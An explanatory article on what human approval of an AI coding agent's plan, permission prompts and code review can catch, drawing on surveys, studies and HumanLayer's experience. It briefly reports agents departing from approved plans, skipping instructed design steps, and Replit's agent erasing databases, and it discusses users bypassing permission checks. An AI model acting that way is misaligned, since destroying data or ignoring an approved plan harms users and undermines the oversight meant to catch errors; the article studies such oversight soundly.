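# What human approval of an AI agent's plan can and cannot catch: evidence from code review

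## How plan approval and code review work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands. A developer describes a software change to a coding agent, and the agent makes it. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 31% of developers reported using AI agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did (both cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

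Many coding agents can begin by writing a plan of what they intend to do. Under plan approval, the agent may not act until a person accepts its plan. Most vendors call this feature "plan mode", and it is also used outside programming. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a plan mode for an agent that builds spreadsheets in Microsoft Excel, and gives the usual reason for having one, that a person can catch a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it. How many errors a person catches this way depends on what the plan shows and what other checks follow it.

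### One task, from request to accepted change

A tutorial from GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, describes a typical task. A product manager wants to add an endpoint to a company's billing system, which is an address where other programs can look up the price plan for a customer's subscription. The written request specifies the format of the answer, lists the errors to return when a subscription is missing or cancelled, and identifies an existing endpoint to use as a pattern. It also requires unit tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended) and an update to the system's technical description.

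The agent first searches the project's files, opens the existing endpoint and looks at how the current tests work. It may also ask questions. In Google's Gemini CLI, the agent can pause its research to offer the user a choice between options or to ask where a configuration file is, according to *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026). The agent then writes its plan and stops. This is the first point at which a person can step in, and they see mostly prose about work the agent has not yet done.

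Once the person approves the plan, the agent edits files, runs commands, reads the results and edits again. While it works, it can make the second kind of stop, a permission prompt, where it asks the person to approve one action. The person sees only that action, such as a command that installs a package. GitHub says that users of its Copilot CLI can typically allow an action once or allow that tool for the rest of the session.

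Some tools and settings prompt for approval much more often than others. In its standard setup, OpenAI's Codex works freely inside the project folder and asks only before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "Manual" mode that asks before most edits and commands. Both tools can also send these requests to a second AI model instead of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and that the company built its version partly because people were tiring of them.

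When the agent has finished and run the tests, it hands over a diff, which shows line by line what the change adds to and removes from the files. Code review, the third stop, means reading that diff before anyone accepts the change. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* recommends that users call up the diff, which takes a single command, before saving the work to the project's history. GitHub's *Delegating tasks to Copilot* explains that the version of GitHub's agent that runs on the company's servers opens a draft pull request, a formal proposal to merge the changes, and asks the person for a review. At this point the person can see every line of the new endpoint and usually the test results.

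The diff is the fullest of the three views, but it records only files. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues therefore treat code review and the approval of actions as separate checks, and their survey of 203 developers suggests that developers who are careful with one are not always careful with the other. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

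### Plan approval in current tools

Vendors often describe planning as "read-only", but they enforce this to different degrees. OpenDev, an open-source agent that runs in a terminal (a text window for typing commands), gives planning to a separate helper agent with no tools that can write to the project, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026). Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, rejects the agent's file-editing tools during planning, but xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that shell commands can still write to files.

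Claude Code falls between the two. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands while it plans, and the tool blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass all permission checks. The block appears to have become stricter over time. In December 2025, the programmer Armin Ronacher found that the editing tools were still available during planning and that mainly written instructions kept the model from using them (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, 2025). A person who opens a plan in one of these tools can usually, but not always, assume that the agent has changed nothing yet.

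The reviewer's choices are broadly similar across tools: accept the plan, change it, or send it back. Claude Code offers two forms of approval and a third option, "keep planning", which lets the person tell the agent what to revise. The person can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it directly. Grok Build lets the reviewer comment on particular lines, much as code review tools do. In the code editor Cursor, the user revises the plan by chat or as a file and then clicks to build. If the result is wrong, Cursor's *Plan Mode* recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, because this is often faster than correcting the agent partway.

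Some plans are approved without a human reading them. Google's agent Jules shows its plan and takes feedback by chat, but if the user goes elsewhere, a timer eventually approves the plan. *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, from Google, presents this as a convenience. Google has since added a second agent that critiques and refines automatically approved plans before they go ahead, and its *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates.

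In some tools, approving a plan can also waive later permission prompts. Claude Code offers one option that approves the plan and starts work in auto mode, where a second model checks actions in the person's place, and another that approves the plan but keeps a prompt for each edit. If the user started the session with permission checks bypassed, the first option instead turns off further prompts for the whole session. Grok Build handles plan approval and permission prompts separately. After planning, it returns to the previous permission setting, and even a setting that approves every action does not skip the plan review.

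A developer who picks the first option on Claude Code's list approves the plan and also gives up review of each edit. These two decisions have little to do with each other. A developer may think the approach to the billing endpoint is sound and still want to see each edit to a system that charges customers.

### What a plan contains

OpenDev's planner writes its plan under seven headings, which Bui lists. For the billing task, such a plan might look like this:

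| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Let other programs look up the price plan of a subscription |
| Context | A subscription endpoint already exists; follow its structure |
| Files to modify | The file that defines endpoints; the technical description |
| New files | A test file for the new endpoint |
| Implementation steps | Add the endpoint, look up the subscription, return errors for missing or cancelled ones, write tests, update the description |
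| Verification criteria | All existing and new tests pass |
| Risks | Some old subscriptions may have no price plan on record |

Plans that developers have kept look fairly similar. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub and found plan files in only ten, 85 files in total. The files averaged 178 lines and 876 words, and the longest had 901 lines. They most often contained implementation steps, the files and locations to change, and information about testing. One project accounted for 66 of the 85 files, and one contributor accounted for 64 of those, so the averages may reflect a few people's habits more than general practice.

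Some plans include snippets of code, but a plan leaves most of the code unwritten. The billing plan above calls for an error when a subscription is cancelled, but it does not include the line of code that will return the error. That line could be wrong even if the plan is right.

### Inspection, code review and kinds of defect

An inspection is a formal review of a design or of code by several people with fixed roles and steps. Michael Fagan developed the practice at IBM in the 1970s. Typically the participants study the document alone and then go through it together in a meeting, where one of them leads and another records the errors. The author then corrects the errors, and someone checks the corrections. Teams inspected design documents before any code existed and inspected the code once programmers had written it, so they left records of what people found at each stage.

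Code review is the lighter practice that most developers know today. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, drew on 139 papers to describe how it usually works. A developer submits a change with a short description. One or more colleagues read it in their own time, compare it with the previous version and write comments, then accept it, reject it or ask for rework. The changes are small, and the process has no meeting or strict rules. As in code review between colleagues, the person who reviews an agent's code is not its author. But the developer who reads an agent's diff is often the same person who wrote the request and answered the permission prompts, and may share any misunderstanding that went into them.

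Researchers commonly sort what reviewers find into two groups, which *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also uses. A functional defect makes software behave wrongly. In the billing task, this line would be one:

`if (!subscription) return res.status(200).json({});`

The code 200 means success, so a program asking about a subscription that does not exist would get an empty answer and no error. An evolvability defect leaves behaviour intact but makes the code harder to understand or change:

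`const x2 = subscription.plan;`

This code works, but the next programmer can't tell from the name `x2` what it refers to. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which flaws like this, which don't stop code from working, made up 75% of the defects reviewers found.

A silent defect is an error that passes the checks a reviewer can see. The term concerns how an error escapes notice, so a silent defect is often a functional one as well. For example:

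`const plan = (cache[id] ??= await loadPlan(id));`

This line looks up a customer's price plan once, then stores and reuses the answer. If nothing else in the program clears the stored copy, a customer who switches to a cheaper plan will still appear to be on the old one. The tests will pass unless one of them changes a plan between two requests. If they pass, a reviewer can notice the problem only by reading the diff carefully.

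### Plans as design documents

An agent's plan comes before its diff, as a design document comes before code. Both the plan and the design document name the parts to build, describe how they should fit together, and leave most of the detail for later. If the comparison holds, research on which errors people find in designs, and which they find only in code, is also evidence about what people can find in an agent's plan. Some vendors already make this comparison. For example, JetBrains' *Plan Mode*, the manual page for its agent Junie, calls the plan a "design document".

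The comparison is weakest on what happens after approval. A human designer usually remembers the design, including reasons they never wrote down, and has to answer for it if the program turns out differently. An agent's plan is text that the agent may or may not follow. In the version of Claude Code that Ronacher examined, the agent wrote the plan to an ordinary text file and read it back before starting work. The tool now has an optional setting that clears the planning conversation when the person approves the plan. With that setting on, anything the agent learned during its research but left out of the plan is lost unless it reads the files again.

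An error that a reviewer removes from a plan stays out of the software only if the agent then works from the corrected plan. Agents do depart from their plans, and *From Plan to Action* (2026) examines how closely they follow them. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how people supervise coding agents, one developer called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Developers in the study kept the plan in view throughout the work instead of relying on the agent to retain it. OpenDev gives its agent reminders during long sessions because early instructions tend to lose their effect.

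## The case for reviewing the plan

Some developers think people do the most good by reviewing an agent's plan, even though agents do not always follow their plans. They point out that agents write more code than people can read. In *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, Dex (2025) describes working with a developer who used AI to produce a 2,000-line change of Go code every few days. Dex, whose company HumanLayer builds tools for coding agents, found that reading it all carefully was "simply not sustainable".

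Over about eight weeks, the team shifted its attention to shorter documents. Before changing any code, an agent researched the existing code, wrote up its findings, and then wrote a plan. People read the research and the plan. Dex stopped reading every line of code but still read the tests fairly closely. The team's specifications, which describe what the software should do, became its "source of truth".

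### The leverage argument

Dex argues that errors grow as the work moves towards code. One mistaken line in a plan can produce "hundreds of bad lines of code", and a mistake in the research can produce thousands. Plans are also much quicker to read. Dex could not read 2,000 lines of Go a day, but could read a 200-line plan.

These figures make it possible to work out when reading the plan pays off. Suppose that a 2,000-line diff will contain ten errors, and that a reader notices half of the errors that are visible in whatever they read. The return from reading the plan then depends on how many of the ten errors are already visible in it:

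| What the person reads | Errors visible | Errors found, on average | Lines read per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diff | 10 | 5 | 400 |
| A plan that shows every error | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| A plan that shows four errors | 4 | 2 | 100 |
| A plan that shows one error | 1 | 0.5 | 400 |

A line of the plan is more worth reading than a line of the diff as long as the plan shows more than one error in ten. The threshold may be lower, because an error in a plan tends to affect more code than a slip in a single line. But if the plan shows four of the errors, someone who reads only the plan leaves eight in the software, while someone who reads only the diff leaves five. The arithmetic therefore supports reading the plan first much more strongly than it supports reading only the plan.

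It also assumes that the plan contains the error and that the reader can recognise it. Under the plan for the billing endpoint, the agent will follow the structure of an existing endpoint. Suppose only the company's own staff can reach the existing one, so it never checks who is making the request. Copying it could let one customer look up another's subscription. The mistake is in the plan, but the step looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know how the existing endpoint works. The line of code that stores a customer's price plan and never refreshes it is even harder to catch this way, because the agent's plan includes nothing about storing data.

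Dex's own examples show how much a review depends on the reader. In one case, an agent researched a reported bug in BAML, a programming language, and concluded that there was no bug. Dex had never worked on that code, but the error was fairly easy to recognise because it contradicted the request. Dex threw the research away and started again with more guidance, and a BAML maintainer approved the resulting fix.

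In another attempt, Dex and a colleague spent seven hours trying to remove a software library's dependence on Hadoop, a data-processing system, and failed. The research included a false assumption that some of the code could be moved without bringing more of Hadoop along. Dex concluded that such work probably needs at least one expert in the code, and neither of them was one.

Dex was also launching a product for this way of working. The essay includes no comparison with a similar team that read all its code, and HumanLayer later reversed its position on reading code.

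### Spec-driven development

HumanLayer's approach is part of the wider spec-driven development movement. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) defines the practice as treating specifications as the source of truth and code as a secondary product that tools generate or verify. Some supporters expect people to stop reading code almost entirely. Dex cites a 2025 talk in which Sean Grove predicted that within two years developers would look at source files about as often as they now look at machine-level code, which most never do.

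The practice has spread quickly. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub projects, and 92% of the files first appeared in 2026. A specification is supposed to cover what to build and a plan how to build it, but the researchers estimate that 78% of specifications in a sample of active projects also contain implementation detail. People's experience with specifications is therefore reasonable evidence about plans.

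Agarwal and colleagues also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. Some of the toolmakers said reading a concise specification had replaced code review, which one found "cognitively expensive". Most users of such tools, however, read specifications only in part or had other agents review them, and several found long agent-written specifications hard to read. Those who read specifications in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed them together.

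Partial reading is risky because nearly all the participants relied on tests that agents had written. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the tests will still pass. Reading the tests, as Dex does, helps only if the reader notices that they check for the wrong thing.

A specification can also arrive too late for anyone to correct it before the code is written. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which agents wrote both specifications and code. The students' requests for a specification had a median length of 120 words, and one was only "you can write the spec". Most of the resulting specifications looked complete, in that 91% explained what to build and why, and 86% listed conditions for accepting the result. But 14% entered the project's history in the same commit as the code they described.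 The students may have read some of these before the agent wrote the code, but the history doesn't show whether they did.

### What developers say planning does for them

Many developers value planning because it shows them what they have not yet decided. One person Agarwal and colleagues interviewed reads an agent's draft while asking "is that what I want?", and another said writing a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself". Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* looked for gaps more deliberately. Some had the agent ask them questions until it had none left, and others had a second AI model criticise the first one's plan. One said "a lot of problems were solved before any code was written".

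Planning can also make the later diff easier to read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. Developers split large tasks into small ones while planning, so that each change touched fewer files and they could test it separately. *The Work Behind Delegation* describes a developer who wrote a "change contract" listing the files the agent could edit, the behaviour to expect and anything the agent had to leave alone. A reviewer with such a list can spot an edit to the wrong file without understanding the code in it.

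Most of these developers plan as well as review code. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 242 developers, most of them in Germany, for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*. One respondent described reaching a shared understanding of the problem with the agent, letting it write the code alone and then reviewing the result. Splitting the work into phases like this was the most common division that respondents described.

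The survey also suggests that people are more willing to give up reviewing changes than deciding whether to ship them. Among the 171 respondents who used agents, 86% wanted a person to make all or most of the final judgment that a change was ready to ship, but only 36% wanted a person to do all or most of the work of reviewing it for gaps and risks.

This is evidence about what developers believe and prefer, and none of these studies measured whether planning reduced the number of errors in the finished software. Most of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit reported that the approach used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long as giving the agent direct instructions.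 After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come mainly from making developers state their goals before they delegate, and that plan modes could help in the same way. If so, people would gain most from answering the agent's questions and rewriting its draft, and much less from glancing at a finished plan and accepting it.

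Even careful planning leaves things out. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they often didn't know in advance how much detail an agent would need, and that requirements such as security can seem too obvious to write down. A participant in *The Work Behind Delegation* said the agent fills some gaps "by guessing", and that these guesses become visible only when someone reviews the result.

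### What plan files leave out

The plans that developers keep give some idea of the information a reviewer gets. The 85 plan files that Abubakar and colleagues collected listed the work more often than they explained the thinking behind it. Fifty-four had sections on implementation steps, 26 on architecture and design, and 21 on design constraints and decisions.

The researchers also labelled each file by its main purpose. The largest group, 20 of the 85 files, was about reorganising code or moving it to a different system. No file was mainly about clarifying requirements or exploring possible designs.

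This complicates the leverage argument. A misunderstood request or a poor design choice is the kind of error that spreads through hundreds of lines of code, but a list of steps and files may not reveal it. A reviewer can check whether the steps make sense for the chosen design, but can't easily tell which alternatives the agent rejected. Current tools may not help much, since no participant in Agarwal and colleagues' study described one that presents alternative designs or records rejected ones.

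The gap may be smaller than it looks. Each file received only one label, so a file labeled as a plan for a new feature could also have settled some requirements. Most of the files also came from a single project. And much of the clarifying may happen in conversation before the agent writes anything down, in which case a colleague who later reads only the plan won't know what the developer settled there.

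### Whether late fixes cost more

The leverage argument resembles an older belief in software engineering, that an error takes far more work to fix the later someone finds it. In 2001, Steve McConnell, who writes about software development, argued much as Dex does that changing one sentence of a specification can mean changing "hundreds of lines of code". Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for evidence of this effect in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016).

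Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm, who reported the effect in 1976 and charted it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His chart drew on large projects at four companies, including figures that Fagan had published from IBM. It showed costs rising about a hundredfold before delivery on larger projects, and much less on small ones. The data points are not public. Later writers often repeated the claim without adding data. A table in a 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources for it, but Menzies and colleagues found that only one, Boehm's book, was based on real project data. They also found a few other studies based on real projects, some showing a steep rise in cost and some almost none.

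They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers on these projects kept detailed logs of their working time. For each error, they also recorded the stage at which it arose and the stage at which someone removed it. The table gives the median number of minutes it took to find, fix and check an error:

| Where the error arose | Fixed in the first review of that stage | Fixed when testing single units | Fixed when testing combined units | Fixed when testing the whole system |
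|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Some late fixes took longer, but times within each group varied so much that none of the differences in this table were statistically significant. The only significant difference in the study was for errors from the initial planning stage, which took a median of 24 minutes to resolve during unit testing, compared with 8 minutes in the earliest review. This threefold increase is far smaller than Boehm's hundredfold increase.

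The result has limits. The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six, and all of them used the Team Software Process, a method that emphasises early review. The records also stop at delivery, so they don't cover what an error costs once customers depend on the software. Menzies and colleagues think late fixes may still be expensive in very large systems, or where an early decision about overall structure is hard to undo. But their data give little support to the idea that a missed design error becomes extremely expensive in ordinary projects before release.

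### When an agent can redo the work

Agents weaken the old belief further because they can do the rewriting. For the BAML bug, Dex had an agent carry out two different plans on the same night, submitted both results and later closed the one the project didn't need. If a wrong plan wastes only a few minutes of an agent's time, a person could reasonably let the agent carry it out before judging the result.

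The reviewer's time is harder to save, because a faster agent doesn't reduce the amount to reread after a fix. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. On Dex's figures, a reviewer who catches an error in the plan has to read another 200 lines after the revision, compared with another 2,000 if they catch it in the diff.

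Reviewing a plan instead of the code saves almost no reading on small tasks. Plans in Abubakar and colleagues' collection average 178 lines, only slightly shorter than a 200-line change. Most practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study used specifications selectively, commonly skipping them for small tasks and bug fixes.

Some mistakes also do damage that rewriting the code can't repair. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention Replit's coding agent, which erased databases. Reading the plan could prevent this kind of loss if the plan includes deleting or moving data. If the agent decides to do so only while it works, a permission prompt has a better chance of stopping it.

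Fixes also take more work once other people have built on the code. Before release, changing the format of the billing endpoint's response means editing a few files and tests. Once other companies' programs read that response, those companies have to update them too, and the agent can't do it for them. The format is short enough to write out in full in the plan, so a reviewer can check it before anyone depends on it.

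## The case for reading the changes

A plan can specify the format of the billing endpoint's response because someone can decide it before any code exists. Many other choices come up only once the agent starts work. Suppose the agent writes the endpoint as planned, but one of the project's tests fails because the response takes too long. The customers' price plans are stored in a slow system that another company runs. The agent saves each customer's price plan after the first lookup, and the test passes. The line that never refreshes the saved price plan could get into the code this way, without anyone planning it.

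The main argument for reading the diff is that an agent writes its plan before it has encountered the failing tests, odd cases and dependencies that shape the finished code. The plan only predicts the changes that the diff records. Someone who approves the plan hasn't seen what the agent will decide when part of it turns out to be wrong.

Research improves the forecast, but an agent can't test code it hasn't written yet. Research can also be wrong, as it was when Dex Horthy and a colleague tried to remove Hadoop from a software library. Once they understood the real problem, they threw away the research and the plans and went back to a whiteboard, according to *Dex Horthy*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

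### HumanLayer's reversal

Dex is Dexter Horthy, HumanLayer's founder, who has since withdrawn the advice that plans can stand in for reading code. He recalled in *Why Software Factories Fail* (2026) that the company stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. In a March 2026 talk, he said the team had tried this "for like six months" and that "it did not end well", according to *Evolution from RPI to CRISPY* (2026), a summary of the talk by the software company ZenML. The team had to replace large parts of the system. In *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Heavybit, he said that rebuilding the company's open-source product from scratch had become easier than repairing it.

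In another interview, Heavybit's *What's Missing to Make AI Agents Mainstream?*, Horthy gave two main reasons for the change. A 1,000-line plan tended to produce about 1,000 lines of code, so reading the plan saved no work. The code also sometimes differed from the plan, and a reviewer then had to keep both in mind. His new advice was "Don't read the plans. Please read the code."

A further reason is less certain because only one of ZenML's two summaries of the talk supports it. *Evolving AI Coding Agent Workflows from Research-Plan-Implement to CRISPY* (2026) reports that engineers who had spent a long time reviewing a plan grew attached to it even after the code had moved on. The other summary mentions engineers becoming attached only to a solution once its code exists, which would be a reason to review designs early.

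Unread code also caused trouble when something broke. Horthy described a problem that the agent couldn't solve, no matter how carefully the team wrote its instructions. Someone then had to investigate code that nobody had read for three months, while the site was down and users were angry. Reading each change would have taken time, but it would have kept someone familiar with the system.

Many of the flaws that concern Horthy are evolvability defects, such as unnecessary error handling or one part of a program relying on the internal workings of another. Horthy traces them to how companies train coding models. In a typical exercise, a model tries to fix a real bug and is rewarded only if its code passes automated tests it hasn't seen. Nothing in the exercise penalises code that will be hard to change, and the problems such code causes may not appear for months. A plan is unlikely to show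 these flaws, and passing tests won't reveal them either.

HumanLayer's evidence is one company's account of its own experience, with no comparison team. Poor plans may explain part of the failure. HumanLayer's planning instructions told the agent to offer design options and get feedback before writing anything. Horthy told Heavybit that for about half of users, the agent skipped those steps and handed over a finished plan. If the same thing happened inside HumanLayer, its engineers were often reading plans in which the agent had already made the important decisions.

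Models have also improved since 2025. Horthy argued in June 2026 that they had become much better at isolated problems, but still made a project harder to work on over time. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove this, because no good benchmark measured it. He cited a Faros AI report on 22,000 developers, which associates heavy AI use with 31.3% more changes that skip review and 28.7% more bugs per change. Those figures fit his account, but they don't show that the missing reviews caused the bugs.

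Horthy still had a product to sell, and the software company Factory announced in November 2026 that it was acquiring HumanLayer. His admission that the old advice failed is probably more reliable than his claim that the new method works.

### What Horthy still reviews before any code exists

Horthy has kept early review but moved it to shorter documents that the agent writes before the detailed plan. The first, a "design discussion" of about 200 lines, covers how the system works now, how it should work afterwards, which existing patterns the agent intends to follow, what people have already decided and which questions remain open. The second, an outline of about two pages, sets out the order of the work and how to check each stage.

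For the billing task, the design discussion would name the existing endpoint that the agent plans to copy. Someone who knows that only staff can reach that endpoint could then object before the agent copied it. This works only if someone with that knowledge reads the document. Horthy sends design discussions to his co-founder, who is responsible for most of HumanLayer's code.

The outline addresses a different problem, which is that models tend to plan all the database changes first, then all the internal logic and finally everything the user sees, so nobody can try the feature until the end. HumanLayer asks for thin slices that each work from end to end. For example, the agent could first build a billing endpoint that returns a made-up price plan, check that other programs can read it, and only then connect it to real data. A wrong assumption about the real data would surface at a known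 stage, when less code depends on it.

The agent still writes a detailed plan after this, but people only spot-check it and save their attention for the code. By June 2026, Horthy was also recommending a review of "program design", which covers the main functions, what each one takes and returns, and how they call one another. Small changes go straight to the agent.

### How much detail a plan needs

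A plan short enough to read quickly leaves many choices to the agent, because a plan that settled every choice would be nearly as long as the code and take about as long to read.

The billing plan includes the step "look up the price plan". To prevent the storage error, it would also have to specify whether the agent may store the result and when to clear it. Other missing details include what to do if the other company's system doesn't respond and how many times to try again. A plan that included every detail of this kind would more or less be the program written in English, but the agent would still have to translate it into code before anyone could run it. Horthy told Heavybit that at that point you should "just write the code".

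In the earlier arithmetic, a line of a 200-line plan was more worth reading than a line of a 2,000-line diff if the plan showed more than a tenth of the errors. That threshold is the plan's length divided by the diff's, so it rises as plans get longer. A 1,000-line plan for a 1,000-line diff would have to show every error to match the diff. A 200-line design discussion of the same change would have to show more than a fifth of them.

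HumanLayer's plans were unusually long. The plans Abubakar and colleagues collected were much shorter on average, so most reviewers probably face a milder version of the problem, with plans that leave more choices open. Horthy's plans were long partly because he wanted them to include file names and pieces of code. AI Engineer notes that such detail can help an agent carry out a plan but make the plan harder for a colleague to read.

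Writing one document for people and another for the agent avoids some of this conflict. The people's version can be short if it covers the choices where a mistake would do the most harm. Horthy weighs how likely the model is to make a mistake against how hard the mistake would be to fix, and is happy to correct the colour of a button afterwards. But someone has to recognise those choices in advance. Nobody would have listed the storage of price plans without knowing that the lookup was slow.

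### An experiment with planning and reviewing models

*Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026) tested whether a second AI model is more useful before or after the first one writes code. The two models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small model specialised in programming, and Qwen3-32B, a larger general model that can reason through a problem before answering.

In the planning arrangement, the larger model read the problem and wrote advice on the method and the unusual cases to handle. The coding model then wrote a solution with that advice as input. In the review arrangement, the coding model wrote its solution first, and the larger model checked it against the problem. If the larger model reported bugs, the coding model made one round of fixes.

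Miller used HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with detailed descriptions, and counted a problem as solved if the code passed tests that the models hadn't seen:

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 78.0% |
| Larger model alone | 84.1% |
| Larger model plans, coding model writes | 75.6% |
| Coding model writes, larger model reviews, coding model fixes | 87.8% |
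| The same review, plus up to three retries using the examples in the problem | 90.2% |
| Both models write solutions, then compare and combine them | 86.6% |

Review helped the coding model considerably, while planning slightly reduced its score. The drop was only four problems, which could be chance. Miller also reports that planning broke 15 solutions and repaired 14, a net loss of one. That matches the scores on the benchmark's original tests better than those on the stricter tests in the table.

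The broken solutions show how advice can mislead. In seven of them, the planner suggested a ready-made Python tool, and the coding model used it without the line that loads it:

`return Counter(words)`

This fails unless the program imports `Counter` first. In another five, the planner's approach was sound, but the coding model implemented it incorrectly. Two solutions became needlessly complicated because the planner warned about cases that couldn't occur. In the last one, the problem deliberately used the misspelled name `delimeter`, but the planner corrected the spelling, so the code no longer matched the tests.

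Miller suggests that a review is easier to act on because it can identify a particular line and what that line should do instead. The coding model also gets to solve the problem in its own way first. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

The comparison also wasn't entirely even. Miller describes giving the coding model a list of permitted imports in the review arrangement, but doesn't mention one for the planning arrangement, where missing imports were the most common failure. The larger model was also better at programming on this benchmark. Without retries, the review arrangement solved only six more problems than the larger model alone.

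No person took part, which limits what the results imply about plan approval. The coding model received each plan exactly as the planner wrote it, so the experiment tested whether a plan helps the model that follows it. It did not test whether a person could have caught the planner's mistakes first. Someone who also had the original problem might well have noticed the changed spelling of `delimeter`.

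The review scores don't carry over to people either, because the reviewing model read one short function at a time, and a person reading a 2,000-line diff has a much harder job. But finished code gives any reviewer something specific to correct, while the effect of advice on a plan still depends on how the agent interprets it.

### When the code is right but the request was misunderstood

People who favour reviewing plans reply that a diff is a poor way to discover that the agent built the wrong thing. Suppose the product manager wants the billing endpoint to return the price plan that will apply to a customer's next bill, but the agent writes it to return the one that applies today. The code could do this correctly and the agent's own tests would pass, so a reviewer checking for bugs might find none. If the agent's plan had read "return the customer's current price plan", the product manager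 could have spotted the mistake without knowing how to program.

Horthy agrees with much of this. He told Heavybit that once the code exists, objections are slower and harder to resolve, and more likely to end with someone throwing the code out. He estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review. He also thinks a change needing even 20% rework burdens both the reviewer and the person who submitted it. These are his impressions and not measurements.

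Joe Ruscio, who hosts the podcast, gave an example of such rework. The founders of a young company had Claude generate the code that sets up their cloud system, which took about a day. They expected to review it in another day or two, but spent three weeks taking it apart and correcting it. The version they kept was about 20% of the original size. Reading the code caught the problems, but only after Claude had generated a large amount of code the founders didn't want.

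Careful planning can also bring out some of the odd cases that, according to the forecast argument, a plan will miss. *Conference recap coding agents AI driven dev conference* (2026), an attendee's account of a March 2026 event, reports that Sid Bidasaria of Anthropic has Claude interview him about such cases before it writes a plan. Bidasaria said the resulting dense plans correlate strongly with success. That could be because the plans help, or because people write better plans for tasks they already understand. An interview can bring out only what the person knows, and they may not know that another company's system is slow.

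An agreed description of the work can make the diff easier to judge. Miller repeated the review experiment on MBPP+, a set of 378 problems that mostly come with a one-line description and a single example. Review raised the score by only 2.3 percentage points, from 67.5% to 69.8%, compared with 9.8 points on the problems with detailed descriptions. The two sets differ in other ways, but a reviewer who has to guess what the code is for will probably miss more. Having the larger model fill in the missing detail before the review did not raise the score further. If the same is true of plans, a reviewer needs a record of what someone wanted, which an agent's elaboration of a vague request won't provide.

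Many practitioners therefore want people involved at both points. Dietert, an engineer who uses HumanLayer's method, describes good plans as "nearly enough" in the slides for the talk *Slop is a Skill Issue*, but still tells the audience to read the code. The software engineer Addy Osmani is more selective about which code people should review. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), he wants people to settle the purpose, design and standard of quality at the start, and later to focus their code review on areas where automated checks tend to fail or where a change could make the software harder to maintain.

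## The case for replacing human approval with automated checks

Reviewing a plan and reviewing a diff both depend on a person reading carefully and objecting when something is wrong. Supporters of automated checks think people approve too readily for either to work. They want software to check an agent's actions and its finished code, and would ask a person only when the checks are inconclusive or a mistake could do serious harm.

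Companies that make coding agents have begun replacing human approval of permission prompts with automated checks. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose another default. Cursor has made a similar feature the default for new users, and OpenAI offers one in Codex. Cursor's reason is that after enough repeated prompts "people stop reading carefully" (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*).

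### How often people turn approval off

Many users have already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. About half of active users of the terminal version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, and such a program can do almost anything.

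According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often as they gain experience, from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among those who had used it 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching for trouble.

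People who leave permission prompts on don't always read them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Only 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

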